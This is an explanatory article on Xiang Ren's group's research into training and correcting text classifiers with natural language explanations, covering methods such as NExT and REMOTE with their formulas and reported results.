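# Xiang Ren's research on teaching models from natural language explanations

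## Teaching with explanations instead of labels alone

A text classifier assigns each piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for an email. To train one, people usually read thousands of texts and label each with the right category. Between 2019 and 2021, the computer scientist Xiang Ren and his students at the University of Southern California (USC) worked on an approach in which the person also writes a sentence explaining the label, and the computer uses that sentence in training.

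Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, give the example of a restaurant review that reads "Quality ingredients preparation all around, and a very fair price for NYC". An annotator labels it positive about the price. From this label alone, a program cannot determine whether "quality", "fair", "NYC" or something else was the reason for the label, so it has to compare many labelled reviews to find out. If the annotator adds the explanation "because the word price is directly preceded by fair", a computer can run that test on any other review. "It has delicious food with a fair price" passes, so it becomes a positive example without a person labelling it.

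In the same example, reviews that mention a "reasonable price" or a "good deal" fail the test, though most people would say the same reason applies to them. "Decent sushi at a fair enough price" also fails, because "enough" comes between "fair" and "price".

Ren is an associate professor of computer science at USC and heads its Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab. USC ISI's *Xiang Ren* profile also lists him as a research team leader at the university's Information Sciences Institute. He earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, then spent time with Stanford's natural language processing group. Students led both of his main papers on explanations. Ziqi Wang and Yujia Qin of Tsinghua University contributed equally to Neural Execution Tree (NExT), which turns explanations into training labels, and developed it while visiting USC. Their co-authors included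 Leonardo Neves of Snap Research. Huihan Yao of Peking University was first author of the paper on REMOTE, which uses explanations to correct a trained model. INK Lab says this line of work aims to "translate high-level human supervisions into machine-executable, modularized programs for model training".

Two kinds of text classification recur in these papers. Sentiment analysis determines whether a text is favourable, sometimes about one named thing such as the price. Relation extraction determines how two things in a sentence are connected. For example, given "Steve Jobs founded Apple Inc", a program should identify Jobs as the founder of Apple. A pseudo-label is a label that comes from a rule or a model instead of a person. Pseudo-labels are easy to produce, but some are wrong, and researchers call training on such imperfect labels weak supervision.

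Judging a rule or a classifier requires both its precision and its recall. Precision is the share of texts marked positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of all positive texts that the rule or classifier finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which stays near the lower of the two. A rule with a precision of 90 and a recall of 10 has an F1 of 18, while the plain average is 50.

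### Three kinds of explanation

The simplest way to explain a label is to mark the words that support it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried this on film reviews. One of them highlighted an average of eight or nine phrases in each of 1,800 reviews, choosing phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away. For every highlight, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. With highlights on only half of those reviews, accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

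Annotators can highlight only text that is present. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) note in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* that an annotator cannot highlight the absence of a word, or the requirement that at least two words from a list appear.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected free-text explanations for a dataset of some 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair has an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues trained a model to produce such explanations along with its labels. The model could then offer justifications, and its labels were about as accurate as those of a model that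 had never seen an explanation (83.96 per cent against 84.01). But among the correctly labelled pairs in a hand-checked sample, only about 35 per cent of its explanations were correct.

Another of their experiments suggests why labels alone can mislead. They hid the first sentence of each pair from a model, which makes the task impossible to do properly. The model still got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words in the second sentence tend to appear with certain labels. A similar model, trained to write explanations without seeing the first sentence, got about 7 of 100 explanations right.

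The explanation about "fair" and "price" is ordinary English too, and Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, classify explanations like it as free text in their review of datasets. But a semantic parser, a program that translates a sentence into a logical form, then turns the explanation into a rule that a computer can run on any text. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, call this the dominant approach to learning from free-text explanations. Annotators can mention only what a rule can check: which words occur, in what order, and how far apart. The remark about the stick would therefore be of no use. However, the method needs very few explanations, and the parsed collections that Wiegreffe and Marasović list contain a few hundred at most. Both of Ren's main papers use executable explanations like these.

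In the 1980s, "explanation-based learning" meant something else. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describe programs that construct explanations themselves, using a set of rules about a subject, called a domain theory. In a standard example, the program starts with a definition of a cup as an open vessel that is stable and liftable, and with other rules, including one that any light object with a handle is liftable. Someone shows it one red cup, and the program proves from its rules that the object is a cup. By keeping only the features that the proof needed and dropping the others, including colour, it learns to recognise cups from a single example.

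The result is only as good as the theory. DeJong and Mooney give the example of a small pail with a suitcase handle, which counts as a cup under the rules even though the handle gets in the way of drinking. They also allow for outside help, such as the hint "try tungsten" to a program trying to invent the light bulb, but the program still has to build the proof. In Ren's work, a person supplies the reason, and the computer has no theory of restaurants to check it against.

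### Explanations as features

The first of two direct predecessors of Ren's work came from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017) set out to teach a classifier to recognise seven kinds of email, including meeting requests, policy announcements and reminders to oneself. Crowd workers wrote 1,030 emails and 235 statements about how to recognise them, such as "Some reminders will have a date and time in the subject".

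A semantic parser turned each statement into a logical form that evaluates to yes or no for any email. Srivastava and colleagues used these results as features for the classifier, which learned from the labelled emails how much to rely on each statement.

Training a parser normally takes many sentences paired with their correct logical forms, which are laborious to write. Srivastava and colleagues did without them by betting that the right reading of an explanation is more likely than a wrong one to help tell the emails apart. Write x for an email, y for its label, S for the statements and z for the list of yes/no answers. Then

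p(y | x, S) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) · p(z | x, S)

where the first factor is the classifier and the second is the parser. The data do not include z, so training alternates between two steps. One step estimates the answers, favouring those that separate the emails well and that the parser finds plausible. The other adjusts the classifier and the parser to fit those estimates.

With ten labelled examples, the method reached an average F1 of 59.8, against 45.5 for a classifier that used only the words in the emails. Srivastava and colleagues report this as a 30 per cent relative improvement. When they used only the statements that mention specific keywords, which they picked out by hand, F1 was 52.2, so nearly half of the gain came from knowing which words to look for. The parser found the exact logical form for just 30 per cent of the statements, but perfect hand-written forms would have raised F1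 only to 64.1.

The parser's vocabulary could not express about a quarter of the statements, such as "These emails are from weird addresses", and each new subject area needs a new lexicon. The more serious limit, as Wang and colleagues observe, is that the method learns nothing from unlabelled text, because a feature helps only where there is a label to connect it with. They also criticise the method for neglecting variation in wording, which is slightly unfair, since one of its operations did look for phrases of similar meaning.

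### Explanations as labelling rules

Hancock and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, developed BabbleLabble, a system that uses annotators' explanations to label text. Their conference slides, *Babble Labble* (Hancock, Varma and colleagues, 2018), show a news sentence in which Tom Brady appears in New York "with his wife Gisele Bündchen". The annotator has to say whether the two people are married, and answers yes because the words "his wife" come right before the second person's name. BabbleLabble turns this reason into a rule and applies it to thousands of unlabelled sentences.

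Its parser needs no training and works from about 200 hand-written templates. It deliberately produces many candidate rules for each explanation, and most are wrong. "Right before", for example, could mean "immediately before" or could refer to the right-hand side. Filters then remove any rule that gives the wrong label to the sentence it came from, which eliminates the second reading here. They also remove rules that label every sentence alike or duplicate another rule. On the marriage task, 30 explanations yielded 156 candidates, of which 10 per cent were correct translations. The filters left 19, of which 84 per cent were correct.

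Each surviving rule votes yes, votes no or abstains on every unlabelled sentence. The votes often conflict, and there are no true labels to check them against, so BabbleLabble estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreements and conflicts with the others. A rule that often disagrees with the rest gets less weight. The weighted votes give each sentence a probabilistic pseudo-label, and an ordinary classifier trains on these labels. The classifier can learn cues that no annotator mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it learned to rely on the phrase "could produce a", which appears in none of the explanations.

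Hancock and colleagues tested the system on three relation extraction tasks: marriages in news articles, chemicals and the diseases they cause, and proteins and the kinases (a type of enzyme) that act on them. Their annotators took about as long to write 30 explanations as to give 60 labels. The F1 scores compare as follows.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
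| Marriage | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Average | 46.6 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 40.8 |

The advantage varies widely between tasks. It is largest for marriage, probably in part because only 8 per cent of the pairs in that dataset are married, so 60 random labels would include about five positive examples. On the protein task, 300 labels are enough to beat the explanations. Hancock and colleagues say that users train comparable classifiers 5 to 100 times faster with explanations, but those figures compare the number of explanations with the number of labels. The saving in minutes is about half as large.

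They also used the same logical forms as features, as Srivastava and colleagues had, and got an average F1 of 37.1, 9.5 points below BabbleLabble's 46.6. Better parsing made almost no difference to BabbleLabble, which scored 46.8 with perfect hand-made translations.

The rules were still rigid. Some reasons cannot be turned into rules. Stanford AI Lab (2020) gives the example of an annotator who says that two people are married because they are "in love", which no fixed list of operations on words can express. Reasons that do become rules apply only where every condition holds exactly, which is called strict matching. Annotators could get round this by listing variants. One explanation in the protein task asks for any of "phosphorylation", "phosphorylate", "phosphorylated" or "phosphorylates", but such lists are tedious to write and cover only the variants the annotator thinks of.

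Wang and colleagues tested strict matching on restaurant reviews, using rules from 45 explanations. Precision was 86.5 but recall was 4.0, for an F1 of 7.7. They think recall was low because annotators, to be sure of covering the review in front of them, write specific conditions that very few other reviews meet in full.

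## Turning explanations into training labels: Neural Execution Tree

NExT, like BabbleLabble, turns an explanation into a rule that labels new text. Unlike BabbleLabble, it also labels sentences that only nearly meet the rule's conditions. It gives each of these a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier learns more from sentences with higher scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. TACRED and SemEval are for relation extraction. TACRED's labels include a person's employer and date of death, while SemEval's include cause and effect, and part and whole. Restaurant and Laptop contain customer reviews, and the task is to determine the sentiment about one named term, such as "food" or "DVD drive".

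### From explanation to logical form

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled randomly chosen sentences and explained their labels. They were given sample explanations and a list of predicates, the basic operations a rule can use. Some predicates check for a word, some restrict its position (Left, Right, Between) or its distance from another word (AtMost, Direct), and others combine conditions (And, Or, Not).

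Placeholders such as SUBJ, OBJ and TERM stand for the names or the term in question, so a rule about one football club can apply to another. One worker identified a man as a club's employee because "there is only one word 'coach' between SUBJ and OBJ". The main experiments used 170 explanations for TACRED, 203 for SemEval, 45 for Restaurant and 40 for Laptop.

The semantic parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). In such a grammar, a dictionary gives each word a category, which determines what the word can combine with, and a piece of logic. When two words combine into a phrase, their pieces of logic combine too. For example, the explanation "the words very nice is within 3 words after the TERM" becomes

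Word(very nice) Is AtMost(Right(TERM), Num(3 tokens))

which is true if "very nice" appears to the right of the term, at most three words away.

Most explanations have several possible logical forms. The parser gives each candidate f for an explanation e a probability

P(f | e) = exp(θ · φ(f)) / Σ_f′ exp(θ · φ(f′))

where φ(f) counts how often the parse used each of the grammar's ways of combining words, and θ is a set of learned weights. Nobody has to write the correct logical forms for training. Instead, training raises the total probability of the candidates that are true of the sentence the worker was explaining and that give it the worker's label. The parser then keeps the most probable candidate.

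This check is fairly weak, because a wrong reading can also be true of the original sentence. If "very nice" comes two words after the term, a reading that ignores the distance limit also passes. Even so, human checkers judged 95 per cent of the TACRED parses correct, and between 84 and 88 per cent on the other datasets. Srivastava and colleagues' parser had parsed only 30 per cent correctly. The list of predicates probably explains much of the difference, since the workers knew what kind of sentence to write.

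The drawback is that annotators have less freedom. *Teach me how to Label* (2021), which uses a text-to-text language model for the translation, points out that a more accurate parser would let people write looser and more informative explanations. NExT's parser also needs a dictionary for each subject area, and running Wang and colleagues' published code on a new dataset requires changing its list of relations and its settings.

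### Strict matching

NExT first applies every rule strictly to the unlabelled text. Each sentence that matches a rule gets that rule's label as a pseudo-label, and the rest stay unlabelled for now.

On TACRED, strict rules have a precision of 83.2 and a recall of 13.6. On SemEval, they have the same precision and a recall of 21.3. On Laptop, their precision is 90.0 and their recall is 7.1. *NERO* (2019), a related method for relation extraction, also uses soft matching to find more sentences.

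### Soft matching

NExT breaks each logical form into small steps and gives each step to one of four modules. The review "Decent sushi at a fair enough price", which failed the strict rule about "fair" and "price", shows how the modules work.

The string matching module scores how similar each word in the review is to the keyword "fair". The deterministic function module applies left, right and between strictly, giving each word a 1 or a 0. The soft counting module handles distance, giving a 1 to a word within the limit and a fixed lower score, μ, to a word slightly beyond it. The logical calculation module multiplies the scores for each word and takes the highest product. The similarity scores below and the value of 0.6 for μ are invented for illustration.

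| | Decent | sushi | at | a | fair | enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to "fair" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Left of "price" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Directly next to "price" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The review therefore matches the rule with a score of 0.6 instead of 0. A review with "reasonable price" would fully meet the distance condition, and its score would depend on the similarity the module computes between "reasonable" and "fair".

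To measure similarity, the string matching module looks at each word alone and together with its neighbours. A neural network converts each of these short windows, and the keyword, into a vector (a list of numbers). The score for word i is then

s_i = Σ_j v_j · cos(z_ij D, z_q D)

where z_ij is the vector for the j-th window around the word and z_q is the vector for the keyword. The cosine is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. Training sets D, which weights the dimensions of the vectors, and v, which weights the windows. Because the windows can cover several words, the module can match phrases too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, it matches the keyword "chief executive of" to "executive director of".

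The module learns from two exercises. In the first, it receives a random phrase from a training sentence and has to find the phrase in that sentence. The error on this exercise is L_find. This mostly teaches it to recognise the same words, and "good" would still get a rather low similarity to "great". The second exercise therefore uses the keywords from the explanations, on the assumption that keywords that support the same label should be similar. For a keyword q, the loss is

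L_sim = max (τ − cos(q, q₁))²₊ + max cos(q, q₂)²₊

where q₁ ranges over keywords for the same label, q₂ over keywords for other labels, and ₊ means that negative values count as zero. The cosines again compare vectors weighted by D. The first term penalises the same-label keyword that is least similar to q, if its similarity is below τ. The second penalises the most similar keyword from another label. The combined loss is L_string = L_find + γ · L_sim.

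Two words can thus score high because they support the same label, even if their meanings differ. For example, if "fair" and "delicious" both appear in explanations for positive labels, L_sim pushes them together.

### Combining several conditions

Many explanations contain more than one condition. For these, the logical calculation module uses soft versions of "and", "or" and "not":

p₁ AND p₂ = max(p₁ + p₂ − 1, 0)

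p₁ OR p₂ = min(p₁ + p₂, 1)

NOT p = 1 − p

These are the operators of Łukasiewicz logic, which *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes as an extension of ordinary logic to values between 0 and 1. When every value is 0 or 1, the operators give the same results as in ordinary logic.

Wang and colleagues illustrate "and" with a rule for dates of death. The rule has two conditions, that "who died" comes between the subject and the object and that it comes no more than three words before the object. They apply it to a new sentence, "SUBJECT was murdered on OBJECT". "Murdered" has a similarity of 0.9 to "who died" and meets the position and distance requirements, so each condition scores 0.9. The sentence scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, although it contains neither word of "who died".

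Soft "and" penalises explanations with many conditions. With n conditions, the score is the sum of the individual scores minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Five conditions at 0.9 each give 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, and ten give zero. Multiplying the scores would penalise length less, giving 0.59 for five conditions and 0.35 for ten. Soft "or" can score too high, since two mediocre matches at 0.5 add up to a perfect 1.

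How much this matters depends on the dataset. Judging by the average number of operations and the share of them that are "and" or "or", a TACRED explanation contains roughly two of these operators, while most Restaurant explanations contain none.

A score of zero also makes it harder to learn from a sentence. *logLTN* (2023) notes that the gradient of this "and" vanishes when p₁ + p₂ is below 1. Training uses gradients to decide how to adjust a model. If a rule's score for a sentence has fallen to zero in this way, a small change in word similarity doesn't change the score, so the sentence cannot help correct it.

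### Training the classifier

NExT trains the classifier and the string matching module together. In each round, it takes one batch of strict matches and one batch of unlabelled sentences. It scores each unlabelled sentence against every rule and takes the pseudo-label from the best-matching rule, whereas BabbleLabble uses a vote between rules.

The score u_j of the best match determines how much sentence j counts:

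ω_j = exp(t · u_j) / Σ_k exp(t · u_k)

where the sum covers the batch and t controls how strongly NExT favours good matches. If t were 5, for instance, a sentence with a score of 0.8 would count about 12 times as much as one with a score of 0.3. The weights in a batch always add up to 1, however, so a batch of uniformly poor matches has as much total weight as a batch of good ones.

The full loss is

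L_total = L_a + α · L_u + β · L_string

with

L_a = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i) for the n strict matches in the batch

L_u = −Σ ω_j log p(y_j | x_j) for the soft matches

Here p is the probability the classifier assigns to the pseudo-label, so both terms shrink as p rises. L_string continues to train the string matching module on its two tasks. For TACRED, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.7 and β to 0.2, so soft matches count for somewhat less than strict ones.

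Joint training can become circular, because the string matching module can reduce L_u by giving more weight to sentences whose pseudo-labels the classifier already agrees with, whether or not those labels are right. L_string limits this by also training the module to match keywords correctly.

Sentences with no relation or a neutral sentiment need separate treatment because people seldom explain why a relation or sentiment is absent. In *Learning to Annotate*, another version of the same paper, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) assign the "none" label when the matching scores are spread too evenly across the other labels. The conference version instead assigns "none" when the classifier's predictions are concentrated on a few labels, which is probably a mistake because concentrated predictions are the confident ones.

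### Where the improvement comes from

Labelling a sentence and explaining the label takes about twice as long as labelling alone, according to Wang and colleagues. Annotators could therefore produce about 340 plain labels in the time it takes to label and explain 170 sentences. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs for relation extraction and ten for sentiment analysis. Mean Teacher also learns from unlabelled text, by training a model to match the predictions of a running average of its earlier versions.

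| Training method | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurant | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels, equal time | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
| Mean Teacher, plain labels, equal time | 25.9 | 52.2 | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| Strict matches | 41.4 | 58.0 | 71.1 | 56.2 |
| Mean Teacher, strict matches | 40.8 | 56.0 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| NExT | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

On TACRED, NExT beats plain labels by 15.2 points, of which strict matches alone provide 11.0 and soft matching adds 4.2. On Restaurant, strict matches are no better than plain labels, and soft matching provides the whole gain. On SemEval and Laptop, soft matching provides a little over half of the gain.

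The comparison between strict matches and NExT slightly favours soft matching, because NExT also uses the unlabelled sentences. Other methods that used them generally gained little on relation extraction. The best on TACRED, at 41.7, was self-training, in which a model repeatedly adds its own most confident predictions to its training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict matches are too unlike the rest of the text for these methods to work well. On SemEval, though, a method called DualRE reached 61.7, 1.8 points below NExT.

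Word similarity alone is not enough either. One baseline ignored the logical structure and gave each sentence the label of the explanation pattern with the most similar words. On TACRED, it had higher recall than NExT (44.9 vs. 42.4) but much lower precision (28.2 vs. 49.2).

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of NExT to see how much each contributed.

| Version | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurant | Laptop |
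|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NExT | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Strict distances | 44.6 | 63.2 | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| Strict keywords | 41.8 | 54.6 | 71.2 | 57.0 |
| Without L_sim | 42.5 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 59.4 |
| Without L_find | 43.2 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 58.1 |

Nearly all the benefit of softening comes from matching similar words, such as accepting "reasonable price". Relaxing distances, which allows "fair enough price", adds one point on TACRED and less than half a point elsewhere. The second training exercise also matters, because without L_sim, NExT does worse on SemEval and Restaurant than a classifier trained only on strict matches.

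The paper's most striking claim is that 170 explanations on TACRED are worth about 2,500 ordinary labels. That is a ratio of almost 15 to 1, but each explained label takes twice as long, so the time saving is closer to 7 to 1. The saving also depends on having enough explanations. With 100, NExT scored 39.6 on TACRED, barely above the 39.0 of the best classifier trained on strict matches. On SemEval, however, going from 150 explanations to 203 brought no improvement.

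### Smaller gains

On Laptop, NExT leads Mean Teacher by 0.7 points, but both methods' scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference is too small to tell which is better. On Restaurant, NExT leads Mean Teacher with plain labels by 1.7 points, so someone with the same amount of time could get most of the benefit without writing any explanations.

The advantage also shrinks with a stronger classifier. The main experiments used fairly small neural networks. Wang and colleagues repeated the Restaurant test with BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text:

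| Method with BERT | 45 explanations | 75 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matches | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| Self-training | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| NExT | 81.4 | 82.0 |

NExT still beats self-training, but only by 0.5 and 0.9 points. Soft matching now adds about 1.5 points to strict matches, compared with 4.7 before. BERT probably already represents "fair" and "reasonable" as similar, so the string matching module adds less. As Wang and colleagues emphasise, NExT does get close to the 85 that BERT reaches with all the labelled data, but BERT already comes fairly close with strict matches alone.

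Wang and colleagues also tried NExT on WikiHop, a question-answering dataset, using questions that ask which country a place is in and require facts from several sentences. An existing system, NLProlog, answered 74.57 per cent correctly. They wrote explanations for 21 sentences about three relations (located in, capital of and next to) and used them to extract more facts from 128,000 sentences. They also wrote five logical rules by hand, such as "if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z".

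Adding the 103 facts from strict matches lowered accuracy slightly, to 74.40. Adding another 832 facts from soft matches raised it to 75.60, about one point above the original system. This was the most permissive setting reported, which accepted any match that scored above 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, only 340 soft matches qualified, and accuracy was 74.74.

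## Correcting a trained model with explanations: REMOTE

NExT uses explanations to train a new classifier, but people often download a classifier that someone else has trained and apply it to their own texts. It may do badly there, partly because it relies on words that happened to accompany a label in its original training data. Users often cannot retrain it on that data because of privacy rules or access restrictions.

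*Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces REMOTE, a method designed for this situation. It adapts a classifier from the kind of text it was trained on (the source domain) to the kind it now has to handle (the target domain). In the paper's opening example, a hate-speech classifier labels a hateful sentence about Sweden being a failure as non-hateful. It treats "Sweden" as a sign of hate and gives too little weight to "failure".

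### Penalties on attribution scores

An attribution score measures how much a word or phrase contributed to a model's prediction. One way to compute it is to mask the word or phrase and measure how much the prediction changes. For example, if masking "Sweden" lowered the predicted probability of hate from 0.7 to 0.4, its score would be 0.3.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used such scores in training. They measured attribution by the gradient, which is how fast the prediction changes as an input feature changes. A person marks features that should not matter, and training minimises

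L = prediction error + λ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

plus a standard penalty on large weights. Here A_nd is 1 if the person marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 55 per cent of the test images right, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored the normal accuracy.

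This penalty can only lower scores. Ross and colleagues decided against raising the scores of relevant features because they did not know in advance how large those scores should be.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, a paper from Ren's group, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to hate speech. Their classifiers tended to flag any text containing a group identifier such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black", so they listed 25 of these words and added the penalty α Σ φ(w)², where φ(w) is the attribution score of a listed word w and α sets the strength of the penalty.

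To compute φ, they used Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which masks a phrase and measures the change in the prediction. SOC repeats this with different neighbouring words, supplied by a language model, and averages the results. The score therefore reflects the phrase itself more than its combination with the surrounding words, so the classifier can still learn that certain combinations are hateful.

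Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They also ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the listed words, assuming none of the articles was hateful.

| Training method | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on articles |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |
| Deleting the 25 words | 63.4 | 89.8 |

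The penalty works better than deleting the words, but it treats a listed word the same way in every post. REMOTE's annotators can limit their advice to a particular pattern of words. They can also ask for a higher score, or change how two phrases interact.

### From a heat-map to a rule

REMOTE first runs the classifier on a random sample of unlabelled texts from the target domain. For each text, the annotator gives a label and then looks at a heat-map that colours the words by their SOC scores. If the colours look wrong, the annotator writes an explanation that describes the pattern and gives refinement advice to raise or lower particular scores.

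One of Yao and colleagues' examples is the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive", which the classifier labelled positive, with a low score for "distressing". The annotator labels it negative and describes the pattern as follows:

- X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive".
- X is negative and Z is positive.
- X is immediately before Y, and Y is immediately before Z.

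The advice is to increase the attribution score of X.

The form has separate slots for the phrases, their properties and the relations between them, so annotators have less freedom than in ordinary prose. A semantic parser like NExT's turns the explanation into a rule whose "if" part is the pattern and whose "then" part is the advice. The parser handled about 85 per cent of the explanations correctly at first. Yao and colleagues extended its dictionary until it parsed all of them, and its accuracy was 92.2 per cent on 116 new explanations.

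### Matching the rule to other texts

Under strict matching, the rule applies only to texts that contain the exact words "distressing" and "attractive". Soft matching also applies the rule to "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". Like NExT, REMOTE compares words and phrases as vectors, but it takes the vectors from BERT.

Suppose that "depressing" has a similarity of 0.9 to "distressing", and "entertaining" has a similarity of 0.85 to "attractive" (both numbers are invented). The soft "and", which NExT also uses, gives 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75. The other conditions hold exactly, so they don't change the score. The threshold in the sentiment experiment was 0.6, so this sentence would count as a match. It would receive the pseudo-label "negative" and the advice to raise the score of "depressing".

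Distances can be approximate too. If the explanation sets a limit of d_ref and the actual distance d is greater, the score is

z = max(1 − ¼ · ((d − d_ref) / (|d_ref| + 1))², 0)

With a limit of 3 words and a distance of 5, this gives 1 − ¼ · (2/4)² = 0.9375. The score falls slowly at first and reaches zero at a distance of 11, whereas NExT gives near misses one fixed score. As in NExT, relaxing the distance limits makes little difference. In one of the hate-speech experiments, going back to strict limits lowered F1 by 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs.

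### Retraining

The advice can concern a single phrase or a pair. For pairs, REMOTE uses an interaction score, which is how much one phrase's attribution score changes when another phrase is masked:

ϕ(p, q; x) = φ(p; x) − φ₋q(p; x)

Here φ(p; x) is the attribution score of phrase p in text x, and φ₋q(p; x) is its score after masking phrase q. If "failure" had a score of 0.5 for hate, but only 0.2 with "Sweden" masked, the interaction score would be 0.3.

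Each piece of advice becomes a target: 1 for a score that should rise and 0 for one that should fall. Training then minimises

L = L′ + α (L_attr + L_inter)

L_attr = Σ (φ(p; x) − t)²

L_inter = Σ (ϕ(p, q; x) − τ)²

where L′ is the ordinary classification error on the pseudo-labels, and t and τ are the targets. The sums cover only phrases and pairs with advice, for each label. If "depressing" had a score of 0.2 for "negative", its penalty would be (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Raising the score to 0.7 would cut the penalty to 0.09.

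A target of 1 is a crude answer to the difficulty that made Ross and colleagues avoid raising scores. If the scores are differences in probability, a score of 1 means that the label depends entirely on one phrase, which annotators rarely mean. But α is at most 0.05 in the experiments, so training pushes the classifier only weakly toward that score.

The main version of REMOTE takes pseudo-labels only from strict matches, which are more accurate. It applies advice to soft matches as well, because there are more of them.

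### Results with equal annotation time

Yao and colleagues tested three transfers between domains. In two, they moved hate-speech classifiers to Gab, one trained on HatEval (a research dataset) and the other on Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). In the third, they moved a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon music reviews to film reviews.

Three computer science graduate students wrote the explanations, but only when a heat-map looked wrong and, for Gab, only for hateful posts. Labelling 212 posts in the HatEval experiment therefore produced just 34 explanations. Yao and colleagues used 1,400 to 1,600 random unlabelled posts as non-hateful examples, though a few of them must be hateful.

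The table gives F1 on the target domain for BERT-Large, averaged over three runs. Distillation was the best of three methods that used the same amount of annotator time to collect plain labels. It trains the classifier on those labels while keeping its predictions close to the original ones.

| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation time | 80 min | 94 min | 15 min |
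| Explanations | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Plain labels in equal time | 394 | 464 | 204 |
| F1 before retraining | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| F1 with distillation | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| F1 with REMOTE | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| F1 with all labels | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

REMOTE gets most of the benefit of labelling all 22,000 Gab training posts, but its lead over distillation is only 0.9 to 3.4 points. This lead is statistically significant for Stormfront and film reviews but not for HatEval (p = 0.096). With RoBERTa-Base, another language model, REMOTE significantly outperforms all three methods on Gab but none on film reviews.

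These tests also don't measure how much the results would change if other people had written the explanations, because the three runs differ only in the order of the training data.

The correction can also make the classifier worse on the domain it was originally trained on. In the Stormfront experiment, source-domain F1 fell from 59.5 to 49.0, although it fell by less than 2 points in the other two experiments.

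### Pseudo-labels and advice

REMOTE's distinctive feature is the advice, but most of its gain in F1 comes from the pseudo-labels. Yao and colleagues separated the two with BERT-Base, a smaller model:

| Training method | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 29.5 | 42.1 | 83.5 |
| Advice only | 39.9 | 45.7 | 85.3 |
| Pseudo-labels only | 45.1 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
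| Best other method with pseudo-labels | 46.3 | 49.9 | 86.8 |
| Pseudo-labels and advice | 46.6 | 51.1 | 87.3 |

The "best other method" uses the same pseudo-labels and keeps the retrained classifier close to the original, without any advice. Adding advice instead is better by only 0.3 to 1.2 points. (Another table in the paper gives different figures for pseudo-labels alone, apparently because someone swapped the HatEval and Stormfront columns.)

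Advice does help considerably when there are no pseudo-labels, so the classifier probably learns much the same thing from both. Advice that is too strong can lower performance. On film reviews, F1 was 86.0 with no advice, rose to 87.3 at a low strength and fell to 85.6 at the highest strength tested.

The pseudo-labels are probably so valuable on Gab because hate speech is rare there. Only about 8 per cent of posts in Kennedy and colleagues' training set are hateful, so 394 random labels would include roughly 33 hateful posts. In the HatEval experiment, strict rules found 329 posts, of which about 247 were hateful. BabbleLabble had a similar advantage on its marriage task, where positive examples were also rare.

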